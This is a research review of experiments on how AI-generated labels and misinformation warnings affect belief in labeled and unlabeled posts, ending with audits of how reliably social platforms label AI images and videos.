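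Readers can also notice warnings without remembering which headlines carried them. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users eight posts, four of them false. In the groups with warnings, about 90% of people later said they had seen some, but on average they recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. After a few minutes, a reader may remember a story but not whether it had a warning, and then neither the warning nor its absence can have much effect. Horne put a warning on all four false posts, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to a false post without one.

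### What the reviews cover

The broader research on warnings is much more positive, mostly because it concerns the posts that carry them. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, concluded from existing studies that warnings reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, by amounts that depend on the label's design and the content. This doesn't conflict with the implied truth effect, which concerns posts without warnings.

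A year later, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), by the same researchers, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), warnings reduced belief in the labeled false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. The researchers conclude that fears of warnings backfiring, by making distrustful people believe a labeled headline more, are probably overstated. That worry is separate from implied truth. Participants also saw warnings on a higher share of false posts than most people would on a real platform.

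Some experiments can't separate the two effects. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) describes a test in which participants saw four false posts, two with a warning and two without, and chose whether to like, comment on or share each one. If people engage less with the labeled posts, part of the difference may come from extra trust in the unlabeled ones. Study 2 shows how large that part can be. Within the warning group, people were 20.1 points less willing to share stamped false headlines than unstamped ones. Comparison with the control group shows that the stamp accounted for only 13.7 of those points and the implied truth effect for the other 6.4. Without a control group, a researcher would have attributed all 20.1 points to the stamp.

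Warnings can also make true headlines less believable. Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles, shown before any headlines, reduced belief in true headlines by 0.12 points and in false ones by 0.08. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found the same kind of spillover from fact-checks, media literacy tips and media coverage of misinformation, in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Unlike a tag, which lets readers direct their doubt at one story, a general warning gives them a reason to doubt everything. A platform that uses both may get some of each effect, and the two could partly cancel out.

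There is less evidence from real feeds. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a Twitter analysis by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, which found that warning labels overall didn't change how people interacted with posts, although contextual or well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. Pennycook and colleagues wanted to test the implied truth effect on Facebook itself but say the company was not forthcoming with its data. Their participants judged headlines one at a time at a researcher's request, and so read more attentively than most people do while scrolling.

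### From verdicts on truth to labels about origin

Readers can take a missing AI label as a sign that an image wasn't made with AI, just as they can take a missing fact-check warning as a sign that a headline is true. The headline experiments therefore give a reason to expect that AI labels on some images will make others look more authentic, but a much weaker reason to expect the labels to change whether people believe the claims those images are used to support.

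The spillover from AI labels probably differs in size from the spillover from warnings about false headlines. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) compares the two kinds of label directly. In its first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for a "False" label and 0.27 for "Manipulated." The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" wasn't statistically significant. If the spillover were a third of the direct labeling effect, as in the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, AI labels would raise belief in the claims of unlabeled posts by about 0.05 standard deviations. With the estimates from Clayton and colleagues, the ratio would be closer to a tenth and the spillover less than 0.02. Belief about a post's origin could move more, because an "AI-Generated" label identifies that origin almost completely.

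Perceived coverage may differ even more. Fact-checkers have to investigate each claim by hand, so it is easy to believe that they haven't checked every headline, and about half of the people Pennycook and colleagues asked in Study 1 understood this. Detection software could plausibly scan every upload, and many people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups expected platforms to use it. Someone who believes that software scans every upload has a better reason to trust an unlabeled picture than an unlabeled headline, even if the software catches very little.

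## Do labels on some AI images make unlabeled images look real?

Labels on some AI images probably do make unlabeled images look slightly more real, on average. Of three recent studies that tested this with images, two found that people saw unlabeled content as more authentic, and the third found almost no change. In the German experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, the gain was about a fifth as large as the direct labeling effect. Two of the three studies looked specifically at unlabeled AI images, where misplaced trust is harmful, and neither found a clear gain in perceived authenticity.

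Earlier research mostly measured how a label affects the item that carries it. In the second experiment of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels reduced the perceived credibility of an AI image by 0.34 standard deviations and belief in the claims it implied by 0.25. Labels seem to affect people's view of the image more than their view of the claim, so a spillover to unlabeled content should be easiest to find in judgments about images. But as Pawelczyk and colleagues point out, that study did not examine unlabeled content.

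### Twelve Instagram posts

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran their experiment in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 mock Instagram posts in random order, most of them about politics. Six had news photographs of real events, such as a protest in Cologne. The other six had AI-generated or AI-altered images that fact-checkers at the German news agency DPA had debunked, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson in the ring with a Palestinian flag.

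A control group saw no labels. Everyone else saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another. Text below the "Misleading" label explained that the post contained AI-generated media and might mislead. For every post, participants answered "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?"

Participants rated images from 0 ("definitely not authentic") to 1 ("definitely authentic"). Each label lowered ratings of the images that carried it by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), or 0.057 standard deviations. This rise is equivalent to about one in 50 participants switching from "definitely not authentic" to "definitely authentic."

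The ratio of spillover to direct effect was smaller than the one-third that Pennycook and colleagues found for fact-check warnings, but the absolute spillover was larger than the 0.011 in their Study 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the absolute size also matters, because platforms are unlikely to label everything and a small increase in trust would apply to a lot of unlabeled content.

The estimate of 0.019 combines the two labels. The researchers had predicted that "Misleading" would raise trust in unlabeled images more than "AI-generated" would, but they compared the two labels' effects only on labeled images. Those effects were nearly identical, which may mean that participants took either label as a general signal to be careful.

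The researchers also designed the experiment around much larger effects. In their power analysis, which estimates how many participants a study needs, they assumed that labels would change ratings by 15 percentage points, about eight times the spillover they found. The spillover was still statistically significant, and it hardly changed when they added inattentive participants back in.

Participants were 31 years old on average, and the spillover seemed to shrink with age, by roughly 0.015 to 0.02 per decade. At that rate, there would be little or no effect on people in their mid-forties. But the age trend may be a chance result, because it was one of five such interactions in the model, and separate estimates for younger and older participants did not clearly differ.

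### Who counts as exposed to a label?

Pawelczyk and colleagues define "exposure" to labels in two ways. In their methods section, participants count as exposed if they saw a labeled image at any point, which would include everyone in the label groups. In their results section and codebook, a rating counts as exposed only if the participant had already seen a labeled image. The published estimate probably uses the narrower definition, since the codebook describes the variable used in the analysis.

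The broader definition would give a clean comparison between randomly assigned groups, but it would dilute the effect by including ratings people gave before seeing any label, which labels couldn't have affected. When three labeled posts fall at random among 12, a quarter of the unlabeled posts come before the first label, on average. If 0.019 were the average effect over all unlabeled posts in the label groups, the effect on posts that came after a label would be about 0.025.

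The narrower definition avoids the dilution but mixes the effect of labels with the effect of order. By the same arithmetic, an exposed post came about eighth in the sequence on average, and an unexposed one between fifth and sixth. The published models adjust for the image and participants' characteristics, but not for a post's position in the sequence. If ratings drifted upward by 0.008 with each post for an unrelated reason such as fatigue, the drift alone would produce a gain of 0.019. A downward drift would hide part of a real effect. Comparing exposed posts with posts at the same positions in the control group would remove the problem.

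### Photographs gained more than fakes

The estimated gain was 0.024 for photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for AI images, which was not. The difference between the two gains was not significant either (0.012, with a standard error of 0.013), so the true gains could be equal, and the results don't show that labels helped only with photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the study was too small to draw strong conclusions about this.

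The photographs showed events that had happened, but they averaged only about 0.63 on the scale, so participants doubted them too much. The rise to 0.65 made their judgments slightly more accurate, so it is not false assurance. A rise for the AI images would make judgments less accurate, because those images misrepresented what had happened.

Whether a rise in ratings for unlabeled AI images is false assurance depends on what share of AI images are labeled. Labels in this experiment covered half of the AI images and none of the photographs, so by Bayes' rule a missing label should have doubled the odds that an image was real. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, participants who knew the coverage should have raised their average ratings from about 0.27 to about 0.43 for unlabeled AI images and from 0.63 to about 0.77 for photographs. The actual changes were less than a fifth as large.

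So the experiment found an implied authenticity effect but did not find false assurance. Participants could not know the coverage and may have been cautious. If people on a platform reacted the same way, a gain of 0.011 for AI images would exceed what the labels justified only if coverage were below about 5%.

If the gain was confined to photographs, an inference from the missing label would explain it poorly. Viewers don't know which unlabeled images are photographs, so that inference should raise their ratings of unlabeled AI images too. A better explanation might be that the three labeled examples taught people what AI images look like, or that an ordinary photograph looked more convincing after a labeled fake. Either effect would help people tell photographs from AI images, whereas an equal gain for both would mostly mean that people had become more willing to believe unlabeled images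 in general.

The AI images may also have been so easy to spot that labeling other images could not make them convincing. Their ratings without a label ranged from 0.11 for a picture of British police and imams to 0.39 for the picture of Tyson, so participants already doubted all six. Participants also rated their own internet skills at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

Viewers who are worse at spotting AI images might react differently. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* describes two experiments with 890 German speakers, who saw posts from fictional charities and campaign groups. The mostly young and highly educated participants in Study 1 were good at spotting AI images. In Study 2, which used quotas for a broader sample, the average participant struggled unless the image had a disclaimer. With people like these, or with more convincing fakes, the gain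 for unlabeled AI images could be larger than 0.011. The "spill-over" in the title refers to the credibility of the message and the organization that posted it, not to that of unlabeled images. Labels reduced both among people far from the political center.

### Judging the image apart from the event

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked participants a question that combined whether an image was a real photograph with whether the event it showed had happened. Someone can recognize an image as AI-made and still believe that the event happened, as with the video of the attack on Evin Prison. In this experiment, the photographs all showed real events and the AI images all came from debunked posts. A higher rating could therefore mean that a participant was more confident that the image was a photograph, or only that something like the event shown had happened. The researchers recommend that future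 studies ask about the two separately.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which a total of 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts, some of which paired AI-generated images with true claims. Labels made AI images seem less authentic and lowered belief in the posts' claims, including true ones. When only some of the AI media had labels, respondents judged unlabeled content to be more authentic.

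This is good evidence that the German result was not a fluke, since it comes from more than 12 times as many people and uses a measure of authenticity distinct from belief in the claim. It is weaker evidence that the effect is large enough to matter, because samples of several thousand people can reveal changes too small to notice in any individual. An overall increase in trust in unlabeled content could also be mostly justified trust in real photographs.

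### Reassurance and skepticism can cancel out

*It Works When It Works*, a study of AI labels on political images by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), comes closer to testing for harm because it looked at unlabeled images that were synthetic. Its main experiments showed that labels communicate provenance well. People who saw an AI label thought humans had been less involved in making the image, whether or not AI had made it, but the labels didn't change how truthful the images seemed.

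In a follow-on study by Sanderson and colleagues, participants saw labeled synthetic images and then judged unlabeled ones. The researchers found only limited evidence of an implied authenticity effect, with a total effect near zero. They attribute this to two opposing effects, with the missing label making later images seem more authentic and the earlier labels making participants more skeptical in general. Both are consistent with Bayes' rule, since labels can also raise a viewer's estimate of how common synthetic images are.

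The near-zero total is more secure than the division into two effects. If researchers randomly assign who sees labeled images, the later difference between groups measures the total effect. They can't randomly assign skepticism in the same way. The usual method for dividing up a total effect is mediation analysis, which here would use a measure of each participant's skepticism and the equation

$$\text{total effect} = d + ab$$

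where $a$ is the effect of earlier labels on skepticism, $b$ is the effect of skepticism on how authentic an unlabeled image seems, and $d$ is everything else that labels do. Random assignment makes $a$ trustworthy. For $b$, the researcher has to compare people who happen to be more or less skeptical, and assume that they don't differ in any other way that affects their judgments of images.

Suppose labeling some images has zero total effect on how authentic unlabeled images seem. Suppose also that the labels raise skepticism by 0.10, and that each point of skepticism appears to lower perceived authenticity by 0.30. The effect through skepticism is then −0.03, which leaves +0.03 for the effect of the missing label. But skeptical people may also be better at spotting fakes, and that skill could explain part of the 0.30. If skepticism itself lowers perceived authenticity by only 0.10 per point,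 the two effects are −0.01 and +0.01.

The two paths must add up to the total, so overestimating one means overestimating the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. A biased analysis could therefore find two strong effects that cancel even when labels do very little. The value of $d$ also includes any effect of labels besides skepticism, such as learning what AI images look like, so attributing all of it to an inference from the missing label requires another assumption.

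An experiment could separate the two effects. After seeing labeled images, half of the participants would judge new unlabeled images from the same platform, and half would judge the same images after being told they came from a platform without labels. The second half could infer nothing from a missing label, so any change in their trust, compared with a group that had seen no labels, would come from skepticism or learning. The difference between the two halves would show how much people infer from the missing label.

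Hoes and colleagues observed doubt about true information, which gives some independent support to the idea that labels make people more skeptical in general. A platform would still be taking a risk if it relied on that skepticism to offset false assurance, because skepticism also reduces trust in real photographs and might fade if users got used to the labels and stopped finding them alarming.

### Headlines, video and audio

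The evidence on text comes from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024). The experiments measured perceived accuracy and willingness to share, which are only indirect evidence of whether people thought a human had written an unlabeled headline. In the first study, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them written by ChatGPT. One group saw labels on all eight AI headlines, and another saw labels on only four. Another group saw labels on four AI headlines and, wrongly, on four human-written ones.

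When all eight AI headlines had labels, their ratings fell by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. Ratings of unlabeled headlines did not change significantly, whether a person or AI had written them. The group with four labeled AI headlines most closely matches partial labeling on a platform, and in that group labeled AI headlines scored 0.14 points lower than unlabeled ones. This gap is slightly narrower than 0.17 points, but it should have been wider if the labels had made the unlabeled headlines more credible.

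Study 2 had about 3,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who saw ten headlines each. Accuracy ratings of unlabeled headlines rose by 0.04 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11), which was not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a rise of 0.008 (−0.008 to 0.022). This interval includes the 0.019 from the German experiment, so the two results are compatible, although Study 2 measured the perceived accuracy of headlines and the German experiment measured the perceived authenticity of images.

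The instructions in Study 2 also make it a weak test of whether people take a missing label to mean that a person wrote the headline. Altay and Gilardi told everyone, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would be "explicitly labeled as such." The control group then saw AI-written headlines without labels, so they had as much reason as anyone else to think that a person had written each unlabeled headline. The comparison can therefore show only how seeing a label affects people who already expect every AI-generated headline to have one.

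Altay and Gilardi also found that participants who saw AI labels trusted news and journalists about as much as those who saw none. This doesn't rule out the skepticism that Sanderson and colleagues describe, because people can become more doubtful about the next image in a feed without trusting journalists less.

Labeling some AI content may raise trust in unlabeled text less than in unlabeled images. Altay and Gilardi suspect that people already assume unlabeled headlines are written by humans, in which case labeling other headlines would change little. People seem much less sure about photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image, and many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Participants who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less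 likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Some extra trust in unlabeled photographs would correct the mistake of taking real photographs for AI images.

A label's effect may also depend on the mix of items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and co-authors in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles, some presented as AI-written. That description reduced trust only when readers believed the set contained both human-written and AI-written profiles. This could help explain why the "AI-generated" label had about twice as large an effect in the German experiment, which mixed photographs with AI images, as in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, which used only AI images. The two studies also differed in country, date and the question asked.

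*From AI labels to trust* reports that an AI label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share. Whether labels also change how people judge unlabeled video or audio appears to be untested. This spillover could be more harmful for video than for images where platforms label video less often, as Meta did at the time of the Haifa case. People who had learned from labeled images to expect a notice on AI content could have wrongly expected one on AI videos too.

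### The experiments side by side

The table puts numerical effects on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for Altay and Gilardi combine accuracy ratings with willingness to share.

| Experiment | Participants | AI items with a label | What participants judged | Change for labeled items | Change for unlabeled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 Instagram users in Germany | 3 of 6 images | Whether the event took place | −0.09 | All: +0.019; photographs: +0.024; AI images: +0.011 (not significant) |
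| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 in two experiments | Some | Authenticity, and separately belief in the claim | Less authentic | More authentic |
| Sanderson and colleagues, follow-on study | Online participants | Earlier images labeled, later ones unlabeled | Whether a human made the image | Less human involvement (main experiments) | Synthetic images: near zero |
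| Altay and Gilardi, Study 1 | 1,976 in the US | 4 or 8 of 8 headlines | Accuracy or willingness to share | −0.03 | Not significant |
| Altay and Gilardi, Study 2 | About 3,000 in the US and UK | All AI headlines | Accuracy and willingness to share | −0.02 | +0.008 (not significant) |

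## Does a missing AI label make a false claim look true?

AI labels seem to make people slightly more likely to believe a false claim when it comes with a real photograph. The main evidence is the survey experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. About half of the people who saw labels in that experiment saw one on every AI image, so incomplete labeling is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

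### From "no label" to "true"

One of the false posts in the experiment paired a human-made image with a caption about South Korea. It said that President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and that convoys of tanks and helicopters were crossing Seoul. Yoon did declare martial law in December 2024, but the claim about the convoys was false. A viewer who sees no AI label on such a post can go wrong in three steps:

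1. The image has no AI label, so AI didn't make it.
2. AI didn't make it, so it is a real photograph.
3. It is a real photograph, so the caption is true.

The first step is only as reliable as the labels' coverage. The second is usually sound, although people can fake an image without AI. The third fails because a photograph shows only that something was once in front of a camera. The caption supplies the time, place and explanation, and an AI label on the image doesn't cover the caption.

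A real photograph can still be weak evidence for a claim if true claims come with real photographs more often than false claims do. In the earlier example, where AI images accompanied false claims more often than true ones, a missing label lowered the chance that a claim was false from 50% to only 47% at 33% coverage, but would lower it to 38% at full coverage. Better coverage therefore gives people more reason to believe unlabeled posts in general, including photographs with false captions.

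### What labels did to belief in claims

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU in April 2025. Everyone saw all 24 of the posts described earlier. For each post, they answered a yes-or-no question about the claim, such as whether a Temu warehouse in China had gone up in flames. The researchers assigned people at random to three groups:

- The control group saw no labels. The instructions mentioned that some posts on the platform contained AI-generated images.
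- The labeling group saw an "AI-generated" label on all 12 AI images and on none of the human-made ones.
- The mislabeling group saw errors on a third of the posts. Four of the 12 AI images had no label, and four of the 12 human-made images had one.

The instructions for both label groups said that the platform adds a label if AI might have generated an image. The table combines these two groups and compares them with the control group.

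| Kind of post | Change in the share of people who believed the claim |
|---|---|
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear change (p = .736) |
| Human-made image, false claim | Up by about 3 points (p = .002) |
| AI image, true claim | Down by about 4 points (p < .001) |
| AI image, false claim | Down from 17.9% to 15.1% (p < .001) |

The last row shows the intended benefit. The share of people who correctly rejected false claims with AI images rose from 82.1% to 84.9%.

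The approximate figures in the table follow from the overall rates. People accepted 28% of false claims with or without labels, so an increase of about three points for human-made images must have offset the decrease for AI images. They accepted 43% of true claims without labels and 41% with them, and nearly all of that drop came from posts with AI images. One of those posts correctly reported that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*.

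Labels therefore changed which false claims people believed without reducing the total. This result depended on the experiment using as many false claims with AI images as with human-made ones. If people reacted the same way in a feed where most false claims came with real photographs, labels would increase the number of false claims they believed.

People were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels, with a $d'$ of 0.41 compared with 0.47 in the control group (p = .046). This is weak evidence of harm, because the difference is very small and only just significant, and a separate analysis of accuracy found no significant change in this ability (p = .10). The result does count against the hope that labels make people think harder about whether claims are true, which would have raised $d'$. Labels also had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their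 answers.

Participants were probably more suspicious than usual because the researchers had described the task as identifying false claims. Even the control group rejected more than half of the true claims. People scrolling for entertainment might pay less attention to the labels and the captions.

### Complete coverage did not clearly prevent the error

In the labeling group, all of the AI-generated images and none of the human-made ones had labels, so anyone who concluded that an unlabeled image was human-made was right every time. But half of the unlabeled posts made false claims, the same proportion as among the labeled posts, so a missing label did not indicate whether a claim was true.

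The evidence that the problem persists under complete labeling is indirect, because the researchers found the increase in belief by pooling the two label groups and comparing them with the control group. Still, the two label groups did not differ significantly in how often they believed false claims with human-made images (p = .26), and the coefficients in the researchers' model imply a slightly larger increase in the labeling group than in the mislabeling group.

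Accurate information about coverage could correct false assurance about provenance, but it would not prevent this error. Someone in the labeling group who knew the exact coverage could still have believed the post about tanks in Seoul. To avoid the mistake, they would have needed to understand that the labels had nothing to do with the captions.

### When a third of the labels were wrong

The mislabeling group did worse than the labeling group on false claims with AI images (p < .001). The model's coefficients imply that people correctly rejected about 87% of these claims in the labeling group, 83% in the mislabeling group, and 82% in the control group. So the errors removed most of the labels' benefit, even though two-thirds of the AI images still had a label.

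That loss is bigger than the missing labels alone should have caused. If people in the mislabeling group had judged labeled posts as accurately as the labeling group did, and unlabeled AI images as accurately as the control group did, they would have rejected about 85% of the false claims instead of 83%.

False assurance could explain the shortfall. If the labels that were present worked as well as they did in the labeling group, people must have rejected only about 75% of false claims with unlabeled AI images, seven points fewer than people who saw no labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants took a missing label as a sign that the claim was true.

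But the errors may also have made people trust the remaining labels less. Many people in the researchers' focus groups expected to lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes, and a few said this would happen faster if an obvious AI image had no label. In that case, labeled false claims would have become more believable, and unlabeled ones might have been no more believable than in the control group. The average for the whole group is consistent with both explanations, but comparing the unlabeled AI images with the same images in the control group would distinguish them.

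On these rough estimates, the mislabeling group did about as well as the control group at rejecting false claims with AI images. The comparison between the label groups therefore supports the claim that incomplete labeling is less useful than complete labeling more strongly than the claim that it is worse than no labeling.

Wrongly labeling a third of the human-made images made no clear difference to belief in their claims, whether true or false. This is surprising, because labels on AI images reduced belief. Participants may have recognized some of the images as ordinary photographs and ignored the labels. The focus groups had also been less worried about this kind of mistake, though one group feared that wrong labels on historic photographs could lead people to question events such as 9/11 or the Holocaust. The survey was about recent social media posts, so it can't show whether that would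 happen.

### Why false captions on real photographs might gain

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken AI labels for misinformation warnings, which would produce an implied truth effect for posts without a label. If so, belief should have risen for both true and false claims with human-made images, as the researchers predicted before the experiment, but it clearly rose only for the false ones. Belief in the true claims also had plenty of room to rise, since people accepted fewer than half of true claims overall.

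An implied truth effect is still possible despite that mismatch. A rough calculation from the model suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two changes, so the labels may have slightly raised belief in both kinds of claim.

Another possibility is distraction. In Koltermann (2026), *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Höltervennhoff says that the strong focus on warning people about AI may lead them to overlook other misinformation. Someone busy looking for AI images might not check whether a real photograph matches its caption. This would explain why false claims became more believable and true ones didn't, because checking captions carefully mostly makes false claims less believable.

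Distraction should also have made people worse at telling true claims from false ones specifically when the image was human-made. But the effect of labels on this ability did not depend significantly on the type of image (p > .57). The researchers didn't measure attention directly, for example by tracking where people looked, so distraction remains possible but has little support.

The clearest statistical result was a shift in response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject claims. With labels, people became more reluctant to accept claims with AI images and less reluctant to accept claims with human-made images (p < .001). The researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the main results, and they present it as an alternative to the idea that people simply judge claims by their labels.

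But a change in response bias describes how people's answers changed without explaining why. An implied truth effect would produce this kind of change, so the result fits that explanation better than it fits distraction.

The control group may also have rejected some false claims for the wrong reason. Its instructions mentioned AI images but gave no way to identify them, so a participant could have rejected the post about Seoul because the picture looked artificial. In the labeling group, participants could infer from the missing label that the picture was not AI-generated, so someone with no other reason to doubt the caption might have believed it.

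An experiment could test this by asking people separately whether AI made each image and whether the caption was true. If labels increased belief in false captions only among people who became more confident that the image was real, the three-step inference would be a good explanation. If belief rose but people's views about the image did not change, they would more likely be treating the missing label as a sign that the whole post had passed a check.

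### Do people read "AI-generated" as "false"?

People are more likely to treat a missing AI label as a sign of truth if they treat the label itself as a sign of falsehood. *Labeling AI-generated media online* gives direct evidence that many people see the label this way. Its second experiment tested wording that disclosed the use of AI and wording that warned an image could mislead people, separately and together. On average, the AI wording lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.18 standard deviations and the warning lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations compared with no label.

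Participants also rated how much each label helped them understand whether the content was true or false. In the second experiment, they rated "AI-generated" 0.21 standard deviations higher than "Misleading", although only "Misleading" addresses whether content is true. In the first experiment, they rated "AI-generated" lower than the other labels, including "False", so the ranking depends on the alternatives. On average, participants in both experiments said every label helped at least somewhat.

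All of the posts in these experiments were misleading, so people who took "AI-generated" to mean "false" were right. The AI labels made the posts less believable but had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on them.

The effect on belief also appears with text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The participants came from a random sample of British addresses, so this result is more likely to hold for the wider public than results from volunteers on survey websites.

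Readers also became less interested in the policy, but their support for it did not change. The label did not make them more concerned about misinformation in online news either, so there was no sign here that a single label makes readers more skeptical in general, which could offset extra trust in unlabeled posts.

Wang and colleagues also gave a random half of participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article, and the label reduced perceived accuracy by less in that group. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when many British adults knew little about the technology. As people become more familiar with AI, they may be less likely to see its use as a sign of inaccuracy, which would also make a missing label less reassuring.

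Labels have even less effect on whether an argument persuades people. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested messages on 1,601 Americans about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). The messages were equally persuasive whether the label attributed them to AI or to a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

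These results make sense if people treat arguments and images differently. A reader can judge an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a picture of a flooded Disneyland is no evidence of a flood once the reader knows that AI made it. So assuming that unlabeled content is true is likely to be a bigger problem with news images than with opinion pieces.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026), Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight short science posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four repeated debunked rumors. Each appeared either with or without a red notice at the top warning that a system had detected it as AI-generated. The notice reduced the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and increased the credibility of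 false ones, which is almost the opposite of the usual pattern.

The notice seems to have raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points, more than four times the drop in perceived accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on a scale of the same length. This estimate assumes that the main coefficient Lin and Zhang give for misinformation (−0.922) is the interaction between the notice and the type of post, as the size of their test statistic suggests. Their study used only four false posts and its result conflicts with several larger studies, so the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

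The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports one proposed explanation, a "machine heuristic" in which people assume that computers are more objective than humans. That alone would make accurate posts seem more credible too, but the article also reports a suggestion that accurate posts lose credibility because they need nuance that readers expect from a human expert. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own judgment, so they rated every post closer to the middle of the scale. This would lower the scores of credible posts and raise those of dubious ones.

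The design also cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of its absence, because participants typically saw a mixture of posts with and without the notice, and no comparison group saw only posts without it. If the labeled rumors looked more credible partly because the unlabeled ones looked less credible, then a missing label made false claims less believable in this experiment, which is the opposite of an implied truth effect.

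## How much AI content still carries a label when people see it?

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report that about a third of the deepfakes they found in posts on sensitive topics on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 carried a platform's AI label. When they uploaded files straight from popular AI tools, the platforms labeled 61% of them. Labeling can fail at several points between the AI tool and the viewer, and upload tests can detect only some of these failures.

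### Four steps from generator to label

An automatic label usually depends on four steps. The generator has to mark the file, the mark has to survive editing and upload, the platform has to read the mark, and the platform then has to display a label. Suppose that generators mark 80% of synthetic items, 70% of the marks survive, platforms read 70% of the surviving marks, and they display a label for 80% of the marks they read. Coverage is then

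$$c = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.31$$

Each step fails at most 30% of the time, but together they leave 69% of synthetic items without a label. If every generator marked everything, coverage would rise only from 31% to 39%, because labels would still be lost at other steps.

Creators can also label their own posts. If they labeled a tenth of the items the automatic system missed, coverage would rise from 31% to 38%.

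A label also has no effect on viewers who don't notice it. In Horne's experiment, people recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried a warning. If viewers noticed AI labels at the same rate, and 31% of AI content were labeled, they would notice labels on about 19% of it. In the earlier feed of 1,000 items, 300 of them synthetic, about 26% of the items that seemed unlabeled would then be synthetic, compared with 23% if viewers noticed every label.

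Some labels are easy to miss because of where platforms put them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reported that Instagram's label didn't appear at all on its website in June 2025. Instagram had fixed this by August 2026.

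### Testing platforms with fresh AI files

In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, made AI images and videos and posted them to see whether platforms would label them. Over three weeks, it put up 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labeled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own tools.

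For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares these results with the upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran in September 2026 with 17 files they made using ten AI tools.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
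|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Many of the failures in March came from platforms and generators using different kinds of metadata. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained that Meta's image generator recorded the use of AI in a standard photo metadata field. OpenAI and Google put the same information inside Content Credentials, but used different versions of that standard.

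| Generator | Where it put the mark | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Photo metadata field | Labeled some | Missed | Labeled |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials | Apparently didn't read the mark | Labeled | Labeled |
| Google | Content Credentials, more complex version | Apparently didn't read the mark | Labeled | Missed |

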